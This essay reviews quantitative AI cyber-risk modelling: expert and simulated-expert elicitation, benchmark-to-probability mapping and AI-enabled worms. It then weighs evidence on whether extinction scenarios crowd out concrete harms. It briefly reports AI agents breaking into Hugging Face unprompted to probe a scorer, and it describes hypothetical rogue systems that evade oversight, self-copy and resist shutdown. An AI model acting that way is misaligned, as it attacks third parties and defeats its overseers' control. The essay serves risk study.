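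Most of those estimates came from an AI system. Nine cybersecurity experts assessed AI's effect in the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the stages of an attack, but the humans expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated AI's effect in the other models too.

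The team also assumed that attackers could use AI without any safeguards and left out new defences, and both choices raise the estimates. But AI has become much better at hacking since the study. For example, no model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack before April 2026. Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and "seven out of nine" is best read as a demonstration of the method.

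### From a test score to a probability

AI developers publish many test scores, but these don't measure the probability of harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to convert scores into probabilities for a single step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already broken into a large company create and install malicious software.

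They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each of five puzzles of increasing difficulty, experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest their AI system could solve. The starting point was 25%, professional forecasters' estimate of the chance without AI. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

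This range is wide mainly because the two groups of experts reached different conclusions. One group's final estimates were between 55% and 60% for a model that could solve the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The other group's were 33%. The first group thought many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought real malicious software involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles shows little about whether a model could help create it.

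Only five experts gave estimates for the fourth puzzle, and they had 15 minutes for each puzzle, so the percentages are weak evidence. The disagreement between the groups is more informative. Better puzzle scores would not settle it, because it was about what the scores mean. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials, which could directly provide the probability for a step.

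### A model of computer worms

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the damage from worms that destroy or lock data. They think the main obstacle for attackers is developing an "elite exploit", which lets a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

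Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and the two months that followed. In that time, attackers used the exploits in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours. They think that with modest changes to the code, such attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

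States carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the 2017 leak is weaker evidence of what a lone hacker would do with an elite exploit. But between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individual hackers regularly released worms. This suggests that at least some people would do so again if AI gave them the ability.

The authors surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round. They asked respondents to imagine that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. In this scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. In the authors' step-by-step model, the same ability added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack.

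An expected loss like this can come from very different risks. An extra $5 billion a year could mean a 50% chance of a worm that does $10 billion in damage or a 5% chance of one that does $100 billion, and only the second would reach the Delphi study's threshold. For decisions about catastrophe, the chance that damage exceeds a stated amount is more useful than the average.

The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but they disagreed a lot about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level hackers are. Their agreement on the total is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because such differences can cancel out. If one person's estimate of attackers' willingness is double another's, but their estimate of attackers' capability is half, both will reach the same total.

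The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The survey ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They don't think AI had met their condition when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open model of similar ability would meet it.

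### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly manage catastrophic risk without such models. They name a dangerous capability, test each new AI system for it, and add safeguards if the system has it, rather than basing that decision on how much harm they expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability is only a source of risk, and that a capability threshold ignores who the attackers are and what they are attacking.

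In the blackout example, an AI system that doubled two of the success rates would cross the same capability threshold whether criminals made 1,000 attempts a year or ten, but with ten attempts the expected number of blackouts a year would be 0.006 instead of 0.6. A capability threshold also doesn't show how much safeguards reduce the danger, or whether that is enough. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit the harm itself. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

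Thresholds have a practical advantage, though, because a developer can test what a system can do before releasing it but can't count the people who might misuse it or know how much damage they would do. A developer that waited for good estimates of these could add safeguards too late. But it isn't always clear whether a system has crossed a threshold, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

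Developers do consider more than the capability test. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies must also weigh how much their models help defenders, since attackers and defenders use many of the same hacking skills. Weighing this already involves a judgement about expected harm, and a risk model would make the reasoning easier to check.

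### Missing pathways and guessed inputs

A risk model can only include pathways that someone has thought of. All nine of the SaferAI team's models begin with human attackers, so none would have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents attacked a company without being told to. The team accepts that its method can't deal with entirely new kinds of threat. A low total could therefore mean that the danger is small or that the analysts missed the most likely route.

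Errors in the inputs also multiply. If every one of the five rates in the blackout example were 50% too high, the expected number of blackouts would be 7.6 times too high. Some errors will cancel out, but not if they have a common cause, such as experts who all overestimate AI.

Analysts can avoid some false precision by using ranges. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) provides a workbook to guide assessors. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, assessors place each danger in a broad band of probability instead of choosing an exact number. To find the band, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A band better reflects how little anyone knows, but it may not help much with a decision. If each of the three chances could be anywhere within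 a tenfold range, the highest possible result would be 1,000 times the lowest.

The poor fit with gradual harm is harder to fix. A cyberattack proceeds in steps from beginning to end, whereas in gradual disempowerment the loss of income and the loss of political influence make each other worse. A standard Bayesian network can't contain such a loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Analysts could use a new copy of the network for each year, but they would then need to estimate how every part of society affects every other part a year later. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

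Defenders of risk models reply that even a model with poor inputs can show which input matters most. In the blackout example, AI that made the first stage certain to succeed would only double the expected number of blackouts, because half of all attempts already pass it. Making the last stage certain would multiply the number by 20. A power company with money for one new defence should therefore worry especially about AI that helps with the last stage, and researchers should measure that kind of help first. This advice could be right even if the 1,000 attempts were a wild guess, because changing that number would not change how the stages rank.

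The reply is a good one, but the approach doesn't always produce a clear answer. In the nine cyber models, none of the four factors explained most of AI's effect, and all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Measuring just one of them better would not have made the totals much more certain.

Researchers can also check some models against events. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and reported losses hardly change, analysts know to review the model. This works for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but much less well for a worm that does $100 billion in damage, because a few years without such a rare disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

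## Whether concrete scenarios get less attention than speculative ones

The SaferAI team chose cyberattacks for its first risk models, but much of the public argument about AI is about extinction. Critics complain that speculative dangers get attention that concrete ones deserve. This complaint can mean that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, that researchers study distant superintelligence more than nearer catastrophes, or that people who warn of extinction avoid saying how it would happen. The evidence mostly counts against the first claim, is too thin to settle the second, and supports only part of the third.

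### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The first complaint became prominent in 2023, when the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and answers it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe. Sceptics still make this argument, and TVW also reports a worry that rules written with doomsday in mind could favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

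Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

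The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did.

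One result did fit the complaint. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the standard. In the third and largest experiment, the estimated effect was a small rise, which could easily have been due to chance.

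These experiments are good evidence about what people think just after reading a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has limited days for hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget, so either could neglect present harms even if the public still worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

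Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions more directly. In their reconstruction, the complaint depends on four supposed effects of extinction talk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.
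- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

They found little support for any of these. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right.

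Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge. Swoboda and colleagues show that present harms kept getting attention, sometimes more than before, but they don't show that these harms got as much attention as they would have without the talk of extinction. For example, if interest in AI bias grew by 10% in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 30%, extinction talk would have reduced that growth.

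It is also unclear what would otherwise have received the attention. A newspaper that prints a story about AI and extinction might drop one about deepfakes, but it might equally drop one about house prices. Some work is relevant to both present harms and catastrophic risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their account of present harms as a bridge between the two fields, because those harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

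### Papers, headlines and money

Comparing near-term catastrophes with distant superintelligence requires a count that separates the two, and the available counts mostly don't.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when its training pictures are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and included the papers that directly discuss extinction from superintelligent AI.

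Superintelligence therefore did not dominate this research, but the review's method partly explains that result. The search terms included "robust", which brings in many papers on ordinary statistical reliability. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, both of which contain a lot of discussion of superintelligence.

The review also can't show whether nearer-term catastrophes got more attention. None of its eight categories covers people using AI to build weapons, and "adversarial attacks" refers to attacks on AI systems themselves. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about a single application with no wider lessons, which may have excluded studies of AI in nuclear command.

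Other counts have similar problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics and found words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers, while bias, labour and the environment featured mainly in the ethics papers. This comparison doesn't show how safety researchers divide their time between near-term threats, such as a virus, and distant ones, such as superintelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 69,290 papers, but put misalignment, loss of control and help with biological weapons into one category.

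News coverage is easier to measure. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count towards more than one kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and manipulation of elections | 50.6% |
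| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Articles about societal harms were seven times as common as articles about existential harms. The share about existential risk was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and smallest in Africa. This makes it unlikely that extinction dominated the news, at least before late 2024.

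The 7.2% figure is approximate, though, because GPT-4o labelled the articles' harms, and in a test it put 14.6% of them into plainly wrong categories. Such errors matter most for rare categories. If GPT-4o had caught every article about existential risk but also put 3% of the other articles in that category, about 470 of the roughly 1,180 articles there would be mistakes.

The categories also don't match the division between near and distant catastrophes. A nuclear war that follows a loss of control counts as existential, while instructions for making a biological weapon count as content safety. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets. Left-leaning outlets published very few articles on AI advising terrorists about biological weapons. When right-leaning outlets covered failures of AI safety, they concentrated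 on extinction and loss of control. This gives the second complaint some support, but the evidence consists of examples rather than a count. The data also end before the Hugging Face breach and the resignations of 2026, so coverage has probably changed.

None of these studies gives figures for funding by type of danger, so they don't test the claim about money. Testing it would require sorting grants by the catastrophe they are meant to prevent, and many would fit more than one. For example, a grant for monitoring AI agents could help against both a cyberattack next year and a misaligned superintelligence much later.

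Near-term catastrophes get some serious study. Hong's laboratory trial, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks and Payne's nuclear games all concern existing systems. Critics writing in Noema argue that an unexpected error by a flawed, fairly unintelligent AI in a nuclear system is more likely to kill millions than a superintelligence is. Even if they are right, that would not show that researchers neglect the danger.

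### Whether people who warn of extinction avoid the details

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he added, in a post quoted by CityNews. Scribner (2026) tried to describe some for Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, but the pathways are still general. A rogue system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down, then attacks infrastructure or helps someone make weapons. Any of these could start a path to extinction, but the article leaves out several steps between, for example, a failed power grid and extinction.

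Others have been much more specific. *AI 2027* is written in dated steps, and major news organisations were still describing it more than a year after it came out. RAND's researchers examined three physical routes to extinction and found gaps in all of them. Larsen has also written a sequel of sorts, *AI 2040*, with different assumptions about regulation. But Scripps News points out that even his most optimistic scenario, in which countries agree on how to develop AI and people settle in space, ends with machines taking over at some vague point.

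A story can be vivid without describing a specific pathway. In Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk. Coxon finds specific scenarios hard to convey. Both can be right, because the paper clip story needs only a goal and an ending, whereas a specific pathway also has to explain how the AI gets the factories.

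### The falsifiability objection

Khlaaf's objection that a scientific claim must be disprovable applies mainly to warnings that give no pathway to catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a broader version of the objection, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He holds that untestable claims are speculation, and that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary proof. He also finds the idea contradictory, because the system would have to be able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could send it off course.

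A system can be very good at pursuing a foolish aim, so the supposed contradiction is the weakest part of the argument. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer that would have accepted their answers anyway.

The demand for testable claims is much stronger, but its force depends on the claim. If "AI will cause human extinction by 2036" is false, waiting will disprove it, but waiting can't disprove "AI will cause human extinction eventually unless we stop building it", because the disaster could always still be coming. A probability is even harder to test, since extinction and survival are both consistent with a 10% chance. Scribner reports that Hinton, who repeated his estimate of 10% to 20% in August 2026, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess".

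Some decisions have to be made before anyone can know whether a predicted catastrophe will happen, so the useful tests are of the earlier steps in the prediction. *AI 2027* made claims about how fast automated research would go. If METR's investigation at Anthropic had found much slower progress than the scenario needed, that would have counted against it. There are far fewer such tests for Soares's argument, which doesn't specify a method. Xing wants more than a test of the first steps before legislation, and told Scripps News that people have to establish a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. That standard is reasonable for a law against one particular danger, but if governments applied it to everything, they could not prepare for unprecedented disasters.

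### How details change what people believe

Adding a step to a scenario lowers its probability, or at best leaves it the same. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 3.1% chance. A sixth step with an 80% chance lowers that to 2.5%.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more concrete detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every case of the second event is also a case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the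 suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

This is strong evidence that detail can mislead, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would leave details out. If details make a story more convincing, people who want to alarm the public have a reason to add them. Careful researchers may leave them out because they know about the fallacy, but that is conjecture.

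Detail may also sway people less in AI scenarios than it did in the invasion of Poland scenario. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field gave AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and by about the same amount whichever text people read. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. One participant objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study in which people wrote personal scenarios with an AI system's help, also warns that a specific detail can make a story less credible if it doesn't fit.

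In a second experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. They should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they added far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

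Someone who reads about viruses, warheads and power grids may likewise treat the list as complete, which gives Soares some support for refusing to bet on one method. However, there are records of why cars fail to start, but none of how superintelligent systems cause extinction. The experiment shows that people neglect unlisted causes, but it doesn't show that the unlisted causes of extinction are likely.

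Reading several scenarios might help people think of more kinds of harm. In a study with 45 participants, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found that people who worked with speculative stories thought of a wider range of harms than people who did not. A single famous scenario could narrow people's thinking by making one route seem too likely and all the others too unlikely.

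### Secrecy, rebuttals and priorities

Some people may keep quiet about dangerous details to avoid spreading them. An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads, such as a way to make a virus more contagious. Concern about these hazards kept engineered pathogens out of the main questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

The need for secrecy explains some gaps better than others. It is a good reason not to publish a recipe for a pathogen, but researchers can explain why a pathogen would reach isolated communities without giving a recipe. Hong's team openly studied the laboratory steps by using a harmless virus. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking claims about a danger, so people can use it to excuse weak arguments as well as strong ones.

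A general warning is also harder to rebut than a specific one. If there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 9.6%. A critic who proves one of them impossible lowers the total only to about 8.6%, but the audience may think the critic has refuted the whole danger. Someone who expects this reaction has an honest reason not to single out one route.

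The same calculation can support the critic's case. If all ten routes require an AI system to escape human control and keep running without people, evidence against either step would lower all ten probabilities. The original 9.6% is only as accurate as the ten estimates used to calculate it. People may plausibly avoid specifics for fear of rebuttal, but that is a guess about their motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, offered a less flattering explanation, which is also a guess. He told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading laboratories recruit.

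Specialists may simply see the dangers in their own field. Field found that only 15% of experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't. Lin told Scripps News that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons, or even worry about them, which could explain why some of their scenarios assume the weapons part is easy. In the Delphi study, by contrast, overreliance on AI ranked much higher when experts from every field named their top concerns than when specialists rated its severity.

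Such correlations can't separate cause from effect, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares people's estimates of the risk before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book on extinction. Of the 89 people surveyed, 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, Soares was studying an event about his own book, and experts who already gave very high estimates had little room to raise them. Still, the result suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who have heard the arguments before.

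Finally, extinction may get attention because so much would be lost. A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while a 50% chance of killing one million amounts to 500,000. Some ethical views also count the future generations who would never live, which makes extinction even worse. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), effective altruism, which treats preventing existential catastrophe as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced AI safety research. This is evidence that the scale of the loss motivates some people, but it doesn't show how much of the attention this motive explains.

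The conclusion depends on the probability of extinction. At the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030, the expected deaths among people now alive fall to 8,300, and the smaller catastrophe matters far more. If each person alive today counts as a thousand future people, the total rises to 8.3 million and the smaller catastrophe matters less again. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about which danger deserves more attention.
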